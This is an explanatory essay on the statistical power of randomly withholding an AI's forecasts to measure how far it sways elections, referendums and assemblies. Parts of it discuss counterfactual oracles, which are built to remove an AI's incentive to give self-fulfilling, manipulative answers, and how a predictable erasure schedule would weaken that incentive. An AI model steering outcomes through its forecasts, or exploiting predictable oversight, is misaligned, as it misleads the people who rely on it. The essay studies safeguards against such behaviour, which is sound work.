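# Statistical power of erasure-based estimates when collective decisions are rare

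## What does withholding an AI's output reveal about a group's will?

Legislatures, juries and electorates make decisions that bind all their members. An AI system can affect such a decision without casting a vote, for instance by supplying a forecast of the result or a recommendation, because people who read its output may choose differently. The recorded vote then includes the AI's influence, which makes it hard to know what the group would have chosen on its own. One proposed remedy is to have the AI produce its output for every decision but withhold it at random. *Erasure* occurs when the output is withheld and the group decides without it. The *erasure rate*, written ε (epsilon), is the probability of erasure for each decision. The group's decision under erasure is the *AI-free outcome*, and its decision after seeing the output is the *assisted outcome*.

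Checking whether an AI's published forecasts come true doesn't show whether it is describing a group or steering it, because a forecast can come true because people read it. Social scientists have argued about the effects of public forecasts since at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern held that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence people and still turn out right. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed how to find such forecasts efficiently, and also how little their accuracy proves. Suppose the announced chance of a motion passing becomes its true chance. A forecaster who announces 50% for every motion will have a perfect record, in the sense that half of those motions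 pass, even though the forecasts set those odds and give no information about which motions will pass. Separating description from steering therefore requires decisions for which nobody saw the forecast.

### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed erasure to address a different problem. Oracles are AI systems whose only action is to answer questions, and an oracle rewarded for answers that come true has an incentive to give self-fulfilling ones. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's share price will be zero within a week. The prediction may bankrupt the company, in which case the system receives full reward for accuracy.

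The *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It gives an answer o to a question about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price three months from now. Usually its operators shut it down with a reward of zero and only afterwards read the answer. Occasionally erasure happens instead: the answer goes to an automated system, which waits for the real value of F and scores the answer against it. In symbols, the reward is

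R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a *proper scoring rule*. That is a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is a common one. Take a motion with a 70% chance of passing, and let F be 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. An answer of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21. An answer of 0.5 raises the error to 0.25, and a confident answer of 1 raises it to 0.30. In general the expected squared error is the variance of F plus the squared distance between o and the expected value of F. If the answer has no effect on F, that distance is the only part it can change.

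The factor I_E makes the reward zero unless the answer is erased, so the expected reward is ε · E[S(F, o) | E], where the E after the bar is the erasure event. Since nobody reads o when it is erased, o cannot alter F in those cases. The best answer is therefore E(F|E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the reward is zero in every case where it could influence a reader.

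For this method to work, the question must be precise enough for an automated system to score, and the relevant events must happen during erasure. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. People must also not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) extends this concern about leaks to influence through any other powerful AI system.

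The random draw is also what justifies treating erased decisions as evidence about unerased ones, which matters more for measurement than for incentives. Paul Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a closely related scheme in which the draw takes place after the system has produced its answer. If the system cannot predict the draw, the selected cases cannot differ systematically from the rest.

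### From an oracle's question to a vote

The design needs few changes to work for an assembly. F becomes the share of members who vote yes, or 1 for a motion that passes and 0 for one that fails. The AI prepares its output on each motion, and then a draw decides whether the output is erased. If it is, no member, clerk or journalist sees it before the vote. The erased cases serve a different purpose here, though. Armstrong and O'Rourke use them to reward the oracle, and people benefit from the answers they do read. In an assembly, the votes taken under erasure are evidence about the group.

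That shift weakens an objection from Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. If an oracle's answer assumes that nobody reads it, that assumption becomes false once someone does, so the answer describes the wrong world. This seems right for a founder who asks whether her startup will succeed, and whose investors will also read the forecast. The objection has much less force for someone who wants to know what an assembly would have chosen alone, because that person is asking about the world without the answer.

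An easier option is to ask the AI to imagine the erasure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) suggests asking a purely predictive AI how likely an event is, assuming that its output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. But the paper warns that if the imagined scenario contradicts the AI's training data, the probability is undefined and the AI could give any number. Real erasures provide cases where the assumption is true, unlike designs that erase outputs only inside the AI's planning model, such as the one in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021).

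Even with real erasures, no single motion shows both outcomes. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme does not also spend that year on the standard one, so nobody observes the difference the programme made to that pupil. Researchers can sometimes get round the problem by assuming that nothing else changes between two trials, as when someone flicks a light switch on and off. That assumption is unlikely to hold for an assembly that votes first without the AI and then again with it, because members will remember the first debate and the positions they took in it. The remaining option, which Holland calls the statistical solution, is to estimate the average effect over many cases instead of the effect in a single case.

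To illustrate the estimate, suppose a council takes N = 200 decisions in some period with ε at 5%, and the draw erases the AI output for K = 10 of them. Seven of those ten motions pass, as do 152 of the other 190.

One may want to estimate *the average AI-free outcome* over a class of decisions. The estimate is 70%, based on ten votes. The 190 assisted votes cannot improve it without further assumptions about how the AI affects voting.

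One may instead want to estimate *the difference between assisted and AI-free outcomes*, which measures how far the AI moves the group. The assisted votes passed 80% of the time, so the estimate is 10 percentage points. Both sets of votes affect the precision of this estimate, but the ten erased votes limit it most.

Or one may want *a tested predictor of the AI-free outcome for one decision*. Suppose the council saw the AI's output on a housing motion and now asks how it would have voted without it. The oracle's E(F|E) for that motion answers this question, which neither average does. It might give the motion a 35% chance of passing, but no vote will ever confirm that figure. The council can only decide whether to believe it by comparing the oracle's forecasts for the ten erased motions with what happened.

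### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small predictor of this kind, a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained to forecast the profit of any one of 26 invented companies. When the forecast is erased, company number i earns 26 − i. When the forecast is public, investors and consumers react to it, and the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 under erasure and the network forecasts 6, publishing the forecast raises its profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

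The network learned only from erased episodes. Its squared error on those fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not, as expected from the design. Once the network has learned the erased profits, every company with a public forecast earns 1.3 times the forecast, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if each company comes up equally often. Suppose another forecaster learned from public cases and settled on forecasts that come true. For the company that makes 6 on its own, it would announce 10.5, because under the experiment's rules the company would then earn 4.2 plus 60% of 10.5, which equals 10.5. Judged on published forecasts, this forecaster would look perfect and the counterfactual oracle would look bad, although only the oracle correctly predicts the profit without the AI's influence.

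The experiment demonstrates the incentive well, but it is less reassuring about how much data the method needs. The horizontal axis of the error plot is the number of erased episodes, and the curves are marked every 500. At an erasure rate of 1%, 500 erased episodes require about 50,000 questions. The experimenters could ask about the same 26 companies as often as they liked, and each company's erased profit was the same every time. A country that holds a general election every four years would need 200,000 years to hold 50,000, and no two would put the same choice to the same voters.

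### Incentive and precision

In the formula for expected reward, ε is only a multiplier, so halving it halves the expected reward of every possible answer and leaves their ranking unchanged. The incentive argument therefore holds at any erasure rate above zero. But the precision of an estimate depends on K, the number of erasures that occur, which averages ε times N. If the council with 200 decisions sets ε at one in a thousand, there is an 82% chance that no erasure occurs. The oracle would then still have an incentive to answer honestly, but the council would have no observation of an AI-free vote.

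Even on the incentive side, a very small ε may cause more problems than the formula suggests. Participants in online discussions of the design have objected that the formula identifies the best answer for a system that already maximises its reward, whereas a real system has to learn. With a tiny ε, nearly all of its experience consists of zero rewards unrelated to the quality of its answers, so learning could be extremely slow or go wrong. People would also read almost everything the untrained system produces. If ε is as small as the chance of producing a harmful message at random, someone could read such a message before the system receives useful feedback. Others replied that developers can skip the learning step on unerased cases instead of scoring them zero, that they can train the system before anyone relies on it, and that a dangerous message is very unlikely to arise by accident. These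 replies seem to answer most of the objection, but they rely on safeguards outside the reward formula.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes an erasure as a case randomly picked for training. Dai disputes the claim that the design is "both safe and useful", partly because training may produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question. On this reading, a low erasure rate also means few training examples, so rare decisions limit both the oracle's skill and anyone's ability to test it.

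Ordinary statistics can show how much ten erased votes establish. The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical distance from the true value that chance alone produces. For the council's AI-free pass rate of 70%, it is about 14 percentage points; another ten motions of the same kind could easily have produced five passes, or nine. *Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for researchers who run randomised trials, gives 80% as the usual target, together with a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest effect that a design detects with the chosen power. At 80% power, it is roughly 40 percentage points for the council. The observed gap of 10 points is compatible with the AI having no influence on the council or a great deal of influence.

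Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, face the same limit in a related problem. They test whether predictions change outcomes by assigning one of two predictions to each case by the equivalent of a coin flip and comparing the results. By their formula, telling a 70% rate from an 80% rate takes about 144 cases in each group. With that many cases, a gap of exactly 10 points just reaches statistical significance, so the power is only about one half; 80% power takes roughly twice as many. They call pairs of rates that are too close to tell apart with the available number of cases "regions of indistinguishability". In their simulations, ten cases per group were enough only for very large differences, and 10,000 per group were too few when the two rates nearly coincided.

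## How precise is an estimate at a given erasure rate?

An electorate can't take 200 decisions in a few years, as a busy council can. Switzerland elected its National Council, the larger chamber of its parliament, in 2015, 2019 and 2023 (Federal Statistical Office, *Politics*, 2020; Federal Statistical Office, 2024), and at that pace ten elections take four decades.

Swiss voters decide on individual proposals much more often. The Federal Statistical Office's tables list 670 national popular votes from 1848 to March 2024. Half of all proposals were voted on in the last 39 years, according to the office's brochure *Politics* (2024), which makes eight or nine a year. But one polling day often covers several proposals. The same brochure counts 323 polls since 1848, up from 309 in the 2019 figures, so recent years have had a little over three each. The Swiss government's *Past votes* directory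 now lists 330 polls.

*Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (Treisman, 2026) counted 146 statewide measures in the United States in the 2026 midterm cycle, close to the average of 153 per even-numbered year from 2014 to 2024 (Ballotpedia, *2026 ballot measure count surpasses 153-measure even-year average*, 2026). Odd-numbered years have fewer measures, with a final count of 30 in 2025 (Ballotpedia, 2025). These totals cover dozens of states, and each electorate votes on only a fraction of them. Massachusetts had nine measures in 2026, but its recent average is 3.7, and at that rate it would need almost eleven such years to reach 40.

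Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people deliberate and make recommendations, show the same pattern. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, tracked 716 assemblies and similar processes in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023. Its full database holds 733 cases from 34 countries, according to the OECD's *Innovative public participation*. The busiest year in the member countries was 2021, with 62 processes. Of the 148 processes from 2021 to 2023, only 45 were national, roughly one per country every two years. Germany is more active, with 58 assemblies launched or completed in 2025 and over 400 to date, according to *2025 review* (2026). However, those 400 span every level of government, and each assembly usually brings together different people.

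A researcher who wants to know what one group would choose without an AI may have 10 or 40 decisions to work with, and will rarely have hundreds.

### The chance of no erasures at all

Each decision escapes erasure with probability 1 − ε. If the draws are independent, the chance that all N decisions escape is

(1 − ε)^N

| Erasure rate | 10 decisions | 40 decisions | 150 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
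| 1% | 90% | 67% | 22% |
| 5% | 60% | 13% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 35% | 1.5% | below 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.1% | practically zero | practically zero |

A small erasure rate is enough for Armstrong and O'Rourke's incentive argument, but at a rate of 1% there is a 90% chance that ten elections over forty years produce no observation of an AI-free outcome. For a 95% chance of at least one erasure, about 3/ε decisions are needed, where ε is the erasure rate. That means 30 decisions at a rate of 10% and 300 at a rate of 1%. With an election every four years, 300 elections take 1,200 years.

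A single erasure is only a little better than none, because it gives one AI-free outcome but doesn't show how much such outcomes vary. With 40 decisions and an erasure rate of 10%, the chance of getting at most one erasure is still about 8%.

### Standard errors and detectable effects

Suppose a country holds N = 40 referendums in the period studied, and the outcome is the percentage voting yes. Suppose the standard deviation of that percentage across referendums, σ (sigma), is 5 points. A realistic value for σ has to come from data on how much votes vary without any AI. Suppose also that the results are independent, which may not be true of referendums held on the same day.

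The variance of a result is σ², and the variances of independent results add up. The sum of K AI-free results therefore has variance Kσ². Dividing the sum by K to get the mean divides the variance by K², which leaves σ²/K. The standard error is the square root of that:

standard error of the AI-free mean = σ/√K

With four erasures, the error is 5/√4 = 2.5 points. The erasure rate affects the error only through the number of erasures, and halving the error takes four times as many.

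To estimate how far the AI moves the vote, the researcher subtracts the AI-free mean from the assisted mean. The assisted mean comes from the other N − K referendums and has its own variance, σ²/(N − K). The two variances add up:

standard error of the difference = σ√(1/K + 1/(N − K))

With four erased referendums and 36 assisted ones, the error is 5√(1/4 + 1/36), or about 2.6 points. The assisted results account for only a tenth of the variance, so even an unlimited number of them would only reduce the error to 2.5 points.

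The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. An estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate exceeds that threshold only half the time. For the estimate to exceed it 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger.

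| Erasures out of 40 | Standard error of AI-free mean | Standard error of difference | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.1 points | 14.2 points |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

A shift of 7.4 points can turn a 46% defeat into a 53% victory, so with four erasures the study might well miss an AI that was deciding many close referendums. An even split lowers the detectable effect to 4.4 points but requires twenty erasures, and most of the improvement comes from the earlier additions. Twenty is the best number for measuring the difference if withholding the AI's output has no drawbacks, which is rarely true. For estimating the AI-free mean alone, every further erasure helps.

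Smaller effects are harder still. If the AI moves the vote by 3 points, a study with four erasures has about a 21% chance of detecting it, and one with 20 erasures about 48%. The number of decisions needed to detect an effect of size δ with 80% power is

N = (2.8σ/δ)² / (ε(1 − ε))

A 3-point effect requires about 87 referendums at an erasure rate of 50% and about 242 at 10%. If each Swiss polling day counted as one observation, collecting 242 would take over 70 years.

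These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the multiplier of 2.8 assumes that the researcher already knows σ. A researcher who estimates σ from the same few results has to use the t distribution, which assigns large errors a higher probability. *Distinguishable Category Groupings in Complex Surveys* (2026), a paper about which groups researchers can tell apart with a given survey sample, adds the same two terms from the t distribution and gets 3.05 with 12 degrees of freedom (a measure of how much data is available for estimating the spread). The referendum example has 38 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier becomes about 2.9, and the detectable effects rise from 7.4 and 4.4 points to roughly 7.6 and 4.5.

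That correction is small only because it pools all 40 results to estimate a single σ. If the AI's output also changes how much results vary, for instance by pulling every result towards its forecast, pooling is a mistake. The spread of AI-free results must then be estimated from the four erased referendums alone, and the detectable effect rises to about 10 points.

The formula σ/√K treats the 40 referendums as a sample from a larger class, such as all the referendums the country might hold. Someone interested only in these 40 already knows four of the AI-free outcomes for certain, so the standard error of the AI-free mean is slightly smaller. The variance formula in *Blocking estimators and inference under the Neyman-Rubin model* (2015) gives σ√(1/K − 1/N), or 2.4 points instead of 2.5.

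The other refinement applies to the estimated difference and comes from a theorem Jerzy Neyman proved in 1923. In Peng Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the variance of the estimated difference has a third term, the variance of the AI's effect across decisions divided by N, which is subtracted from the sum of the other two. If the effect has a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error falls from 2.6 to 2.5. Researchers can't estimate this term from the data because they never observe both outcomes for the same referendum, so they usually leave it out and accept a standard error that is slightly too large.

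### Dividing by the erasure rate

Inverse-probability weighting, a standard method for experiments in which cases have different chances of selection, weights each selected case by one divided by its chance of selection. Applied to erasure, it divides the sum of the erased outcomes by εN, the expected number of erasures, while the ordinary mean divides by K, the actual number.

The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true value over all possible draws, but each group gets only one draw. With 40 referendums and a rate of 10%, the method divides by four, the expected number of erasures, however many actually occur. Suppose all 40 referendums would have produced 50% yes without the AI. If the draw erases three of them, the estimate is 150/4, or 37.5%. Six erasures give 75%, and nine give an impossible 112.5%. With no erasures, the estimate is 0%.

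*Inference with weights* (2025) gives the variance when a separate coin flip decides each case. For the AI-free mean it is

(1/N²) · Σ ((1 − ε)/ε) · Y²

where Y is the AI-free outcome of each decision and Σ adds up all N decisions. At a rate of 10%, the factor (1 − ε)/ε equals 9. With outcomes near 50%, the standard error is about 24 points, against about 2.5 for the plain mean of four erased referendums.

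The Y² term makes the error large. The plain mean's error depends on σ, the distance of outcomes from their own average, but here the error depends on their distance from zero, and vote shares are far from zero. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (Colnet et al., 2022) uses a similar formula for the difference between two groups. In the referendum example, that formula gives a standard error of about 26 points instead of 2.6. The choice of scale alone can change the result. Recording each vote share as its distance from 50%, so that 53% becomes 3, would cut the error of the AI-free mean from 24 points to 2.4.

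The usual fix is the Hájek estimator, which divides by the actual total of the weights in the sample. One advantage, according to *Adjusting auxiliary variables under approximate neighborhood interference* (2024), is that adding a constant to every outcome doesn't affect the estimator's precision. The estimator is no longer exactly unbiased, but in a simulation in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) it had a smaller standard deviation than plain weighting and added little bias.

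When every decision has the same erasure rate, the weights are equal and the Hájek estimate is the plain mean of the erased outcomes. If an assembly instead erases, for example, 20% of outputs on minor motions and 5% on budgets, a plain mean would give minor motions too much influence, and the Hájek estimate would correct for that.

### Fixing the number of erasures in advance

Flipping a coin for each decision leaves K to chance. An alternative is to choose K beforehand and draw that many decisions at random. Each decision still has the same probability of erasure, K/N, but there is no chance of ending up with no data.

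Fixing K also improves precision on average. The variance of the AI-free mean is σ²/K, so when K varies, the average variance is σ² times the average of 1/K. This average is larger than one divided by the average K, because a fall in K raises 1/K by more than an equal rise lowers it. For example, dropping from four erasures to two adds 0.25 to 1/K, while rising from four to six subtracts only about 0.08.

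In the referendum example, with coin flips at 10%, the average of 1/K is about 0.32 when at least one erasure occurs, compared with 0.25 when K is fixed at four. This raises the standard error from 2.5 to about 2.8 points, roughly what it would be with K fixed at three. Colnet and colleagues use a bound showing that, if draws without any erasure count as zero, the average of 1/K is at most 2/((N + 1)ε), or about twice its value under a fixed K.

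But a fixed K makes the later draws partly predictable, which matters more for an AI than for a drug trial. Once four erasures have occurred, anyone who has kept count knows that people will see every remaining output. A counterfactual oracle that knew this would expect no reward for accuracy on those questions and would lose its incentive to answer honestly. A sealed list doesn't fully solve the problem, because members of the group notice when an output fails to appear. Hiding the running count from the AI would help, as would keeping K secret at least until the period ends. Coin flips avoid the problem entirely, and for a council with hundreds of motions they reduce precision only slightly.

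Fixing K also requires knowing N in advance, which is easy for scheduled elections but harder for an assembly whose agenda is still open. Erasing one output in every successive block of ten decisions avoids this problem, but it makes it even easier to predict whether the last outputs in each block will be erased.

### The smallest possible p-value

With two or three erasures, the bell curve that produces the figure of 1.96 may be a poor approximation. The permutation test, which Ronald Fisher introduced in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), does not rely on it. The test starts by assuming that the AI's output has no effect on any decision, so the results would have been the same whichever decisions the draw had picked. The researcher can therefore keep the results fixed and calculate the difference that each possible draw would have given. The one-sided p-value is the share of draws that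 give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

There are C(N, K) ways to choose K decisions out of N, and under a fixed K they are all equally likely. The real draw is one of them and always matches itself, so the p-value can never be lower than

1/C(N, K)

With one erasure in ten elections, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. Even if a party narrowly won the nine assisted elections and lost the erased one by 40 points, the result would not be significant at the usual 5% level. With two erasures there are 45 possible draws, and the p-value can reach about 0.02, but only if the two erased elections have the two most extreme results. A researcher who looks for effects in both directions would normally double these values, to 0.2 and about 0.04. With five erasures there are 252 possible draws, and the minimum falls to 0.004. The minimum is much less of an obstacle with 40 decisions,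 where it is 0.025 for one erasure and about one in 91,000 for four.

A low limit on the p-value makes a significant result possible but does not make it likely. The council with 200 decisions has a huge number of possible draws, but its p-value is still high. Seven of its ten erased motions passed, compared with 80% of the others, and about a third of all possible draws would include seven or fewer passing motions.

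The test still works if coin flips determined K, the number of erasures, provided the researcher compares the real draw only with draws that have the same K. Ding points out that a coin-flip experiment becomes a fixed-K experiment once K is taken as given.

### Yes/no outcomes

When the only record of a decision is whether the motion passed, σ depends on the pass rate. An outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). With an AI-free pass rate p₀ and an assisted pass rate p₁, the standard error of the difference is

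√( p₀(1 − p₀)/K + p₁(1 − p₁)/(N − K) )

At a pass rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, its largest possible value. Recording only pass or fail also discards information. When votes usually come out close to 50% and the AI shifts them only slightly, detecting its influence takes about 1.6 times as many decisions with pass rates as with vote shares.

The formula of Gower-Winter and Krempl for the number of cases needed in each of two equal groups applies here too, although they compare two predictions and not a shown output with a withheld one. With p̄ as the average of the two rates, it simplifies to

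n = 3.84 · 2p̄(1 − p̄) / (p₀ − p₁)²

Distinguishing a pass rate of 0.5 from one of 0.6 takes about 190 cases per group, but the power is again only about 50% because the constant 3.84 is 1.96 squared. Replacing 1.96 with 2.8, for 80% power, raises the requirement to about 390 cases per group, or 780 motions in all. At an erasure rate of 10%, the same 80% power takes around 2,200 motions, about 220 of them erased.

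The formula can also be solved for the region of indistinguishability when the number of cases is fixed. With 40 motions, 20 of them erased, and an AI-free pass rate of 50%, the region includes any assisted pass rate between roughly 20% and 80%.

With only four erasures out of 40 motions, a study can miss even a very large effect. Suppose half of all motions would pass without the AI, but every motion passes when people see its output. All 36 assisted motions then pass. Fisher's exact test, which is the permutation test for yes/no outcomes, gives a significant result only if at least two of the four erased motions fail, which has an 11 in 16 (69%) chance of happening. The study would therefore fall short of 80% power, even though seeing the AI's output guarantees that a motion passes.

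Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried their method on real data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had randomised where recommended items appeared on the page. Treating position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, they found a significant difference between left and right placement in the data for men (p = 0.014). The effect was so small that the method detected it in only about 9% of random samples of 10,000 and about 52% of samples of 100,000. No electorate or assembly will make that many collective decisions, so an influence this small can't be reliably detected in rare decisions at any erasure rate.

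Larger effects can also escape detection if they cancel out. If an AI raises support for half of all motions by 10 points and lowers it for the other half by the same amount, its average effect is zero, and more erasures only make the estimate of that average more precise. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge this limit in their own test, which can show that predictions change outcomes but cannot rule this out. A researcher who suspects such a pattern has to estimate the effect separately for each kind of motion, with about half the erasures for each.

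## What counts as one independent observation?

A national referendum can reasonably be counted as a single observation, even though it produces millions of ballots, because voters don't decide independently. If they did, as if each tossed a coin, the yes share among a million voters would typically vary by only 0.05 percentage points from one referendum to the next. Real results vary by whole percentage points because voters share candidates, news and events. A recession or a scandal moves many of them in the same direction.

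Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model on state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. The model predicts that doubling the number of voters makes the typical margin between the parties 29% smaller, but their fitted curve falls by only about 10%. California cast 38 times as many votes as Vermont in 2000. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its result would be about one-sixth as uncertain as Vermont's, but they found that it was not appreciably less uncertain. To check that shared swings were the cause, they removed the national swing from each year's results by congressional district and shuffled the districts among the states, which broke up state and regional swings too. The margins then shrank with size almost exactly as the coin-toss model predicts.

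### The effective number of units

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures how alike the results of units in one cluster are, such as regions voting in the same election. It is the share of the total variance that members of a cluster have in common. Take a country with m regions, and record each region's result as its distance from that region's usual result, with standard deviation σ. The sum of the m results contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their mean:

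σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

Independent regions would have a variance of σ²/m. The correlated regions are therefore worth fewer independent ones:

effective number of units = m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 regions and ρ = 0.5, this is 50/25.5, or 1.96. An election in which all 50 regions vote without the AI gives about as much information about the typical AI-free result as two independent regions would.

| ρ | Effective number, 50 regions | Effective number, 1,000 regions |
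|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However many regions there are, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, so cutting a country into smaller pieces soon stops helping.

The same formula works for ballots. A yes/no ballot has a variance of 0.25 when opinion is evenly split. If the yes share has a standard deviation of 5 points across referendums, ballots in the same referendum share a variance of 0.05², or 0.0025, which makes ρ 0.0025/0.25, or 0.01. Even this small correlation makes three million ballots from one referendum worth only about 100 independent ones. The mean of 100 independent ballots has a standard error of 5 points, the same as the standard deviation of a single referendum, so counting ballots gives the same answer as counting referendums once the correlation is included.

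The whole group also shares a single decision. An electorate gets one government or one law, and if a party replaces its candidate because of an AI's forecasts, the choice changes on every ballot at once.

### Withholding from people, regions or everyone

A researcher who can't wait for more elections might withhold the AI's output from some regions within one election and compare them with the rest. The correlation that makes 50 regions worth only two then becomes an advantage. Each region's result consists of a national swing and a part of its own. The swing appears in the averages of both groups and cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. With K regions erased, what remains is

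standard error of the difference = σ√((1 − ρ)(1/K + 1/(m − K)))

Suppose regional results have a standard deviation of 5 points and ρ is 0.5. Erasing the output in 25 of 50 regions gives a standard error of 1 point and a minimum detectable effect of 2.8 points. National results in the same country would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so erasing the output in 20 of 40 national referendums would give a minimum detectable effect of 3.2 points. By this calculation, one day of voting across 50 regions can detect a smaller effect than 40 national referendums can.

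The regional design can also estimate how the country would have voted that day without the AI, with a standard error of about half a point if the regions are equally large. Its estimate of the average AI-free outcome over many elections has a much larger standard error, 3.6 points, the same as for one nationwide erasure, because the 25 erased regions all share one national swing. One election also can't show how much the AI's effect varies between elections. If an AI moves votes by 1 point in quiet years and 6 in a crisis, adding more regions in a quiet year won't reveal the difference.

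Withholding the AI from individuals gives even more units. With 20,000 volunteers, half of them without the AI, the standard error on an evenly split vote is 0.7 percentage points and the minimum detectable effect is about 2 points. Ballots are secret, so the researcher would have to rely on volunteers to report how they voted. A more basic problem is that each volunteer without the AI still lives in a society that has it.

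| Output withheld from | Minimum detectable effect | Influence that can still arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 20,000 volunteers | 2.0 points | Conversation, media, campaigns, other AIs |
| 25 of 50 regions | 2.8 points | National media and campaigns, contacts in other regions, other AIs |
| Everyone, in 20 of 40 referendums | 3.2 points | Other AIs, foreign media, influence left over from earlier decisions |

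Regional randomisation works best when politics is local and the AI's output stays where its operators send it, as with advice to separate town councils on local matters. It works badly for a national election because newspapers and television cover the whole country and people have relatives and colleagues in other regions. The subtraction that removes the effect of a national scandal also removes any influence of the AI that reaches everyone equally. If a party reads the AI's forecasts and drops an unpopular tax, its support might rise by 4 points in every region, erased or not, and the estimated effect would be zero.

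### Interference

*Interference* occurs when giving the AI's output to some people or groups changes outcomes for those who weren't given it. A voter in an erased region can hear the AI's argument from a colleague, read it in an article that an AI wrote, or ask another chatbot. These indirect routes may well reach more people than the AI does directly. A Pew survey of 5,273 US adults in October 2026 found that only 8% used chatbots for information about that year's elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). In a May poll of registered voters, 15% planned to ask a chatbot for political information, and Caucus AI judged that many more were likely to see AI election information in search results (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*).

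Suppose the erased side still receives a share s of the AI's influence, and that outcomes respond in proportion. The expected difference between the two sides is then

(1 − s) × true effect

With s = 0.4, a true effect of 5 points appears as 3 points on average, whether the study has 50 regions or 5,000. More regions only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. In the example with 50 regions, a 95% confidence interval would include the true 5 points about half the time, but with 200 regions only about 2% of the time. Extra erasures do help to show that the AI has some effect, but at s = 0.4 this takes 2.8 times as many as it would without interference.

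Statistical adjustment for background differences doesn't solve this either. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) simulated experiments that switch units back and forth between treatment and control. Spillover biased the estimates from all four methods downwards by similar amounts, and the bias grew with the amount of spillover. The adjustments could not remove this bias because spillover had already affected the outcomes being adjusted.

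The bias is usually towards zero, because contact tends to make the two sides more alike, but it can also be away from zero. Voters without the AI might turn against a proposal because their neighbours' chatbots favour it, and the difference between the two sides would then exaggerate the AI's effect. Influence can also carry over from one decision to the next, which can bias the estimate even when an erasure covers the whole electorate. In the switchback simulations, mild carryover shrank the estimate, and severe carryover could reverse its sign.

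### Correcting for mixed exposure

If researchers know how much of the AI's influence reaches each side, they can divide the estimated effect by the difference. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (Kuriksha and Hung, 2026) gives such a correction for social platforms, using the example of a feature that two people share, such as an improvement to calls. The experiment enrols a share p of users and randomly assigns each to a test group, which should have the feature, or a control group, which should not. But a call between a test user and a control user can have only one version, so a coin flip decides which one they get.

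On average, a test user then has the feature on a share 1 − p/4 of connections and a control user on p/4, so the gap in exposure is 1 − p/2. With half of all users enrolled (p = 0.5), the shares are 87.5% and 12.5%, a gap of 75 percentage points. Kuriksha and Hung simulated this case 20,000 times on a week of data from a real communication platform, with a true effect of 1%. The plain difference between the groups averaged 0.749%. Dividing it by the gap in exposure, which gives the Wald estimator, produced an average of 0.999%, but with a standard error about a third larger.

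Many platforms also keep a *holdout group*, randomly chosen users who never receive new features. When a share f of users is in this frozen group, none of their connections carries the feature, even if the other person is a test user. The gap in exposure among everyone else falls to

(1 − f)(1 − p/2)

With 20% of users frozen and half of the others enrolled, the gap is 60%, so the plain difference would show an effect of only 0.6% when the true effect is 1%. If the holdout group is large, the correction matters even when the experiment is small. When the true effect is close to zero, this design is most precise with two-thirds of users enrolled. Enrolling everyone instead makes the variance about 19% larger, because the additional mixed connections add more variance than the additional users remove.

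The platform can compute the gap needed for this correction because it decides which version each connection uses. Nobody assigns conversations between voters, so a researcher applying the correction to an electorate would have to guess how much influence leaks. If an erasure study finds a difference of 3 points and the leaked share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the true effect could be between 3.75 and 7.5 points, before allowing for chance.

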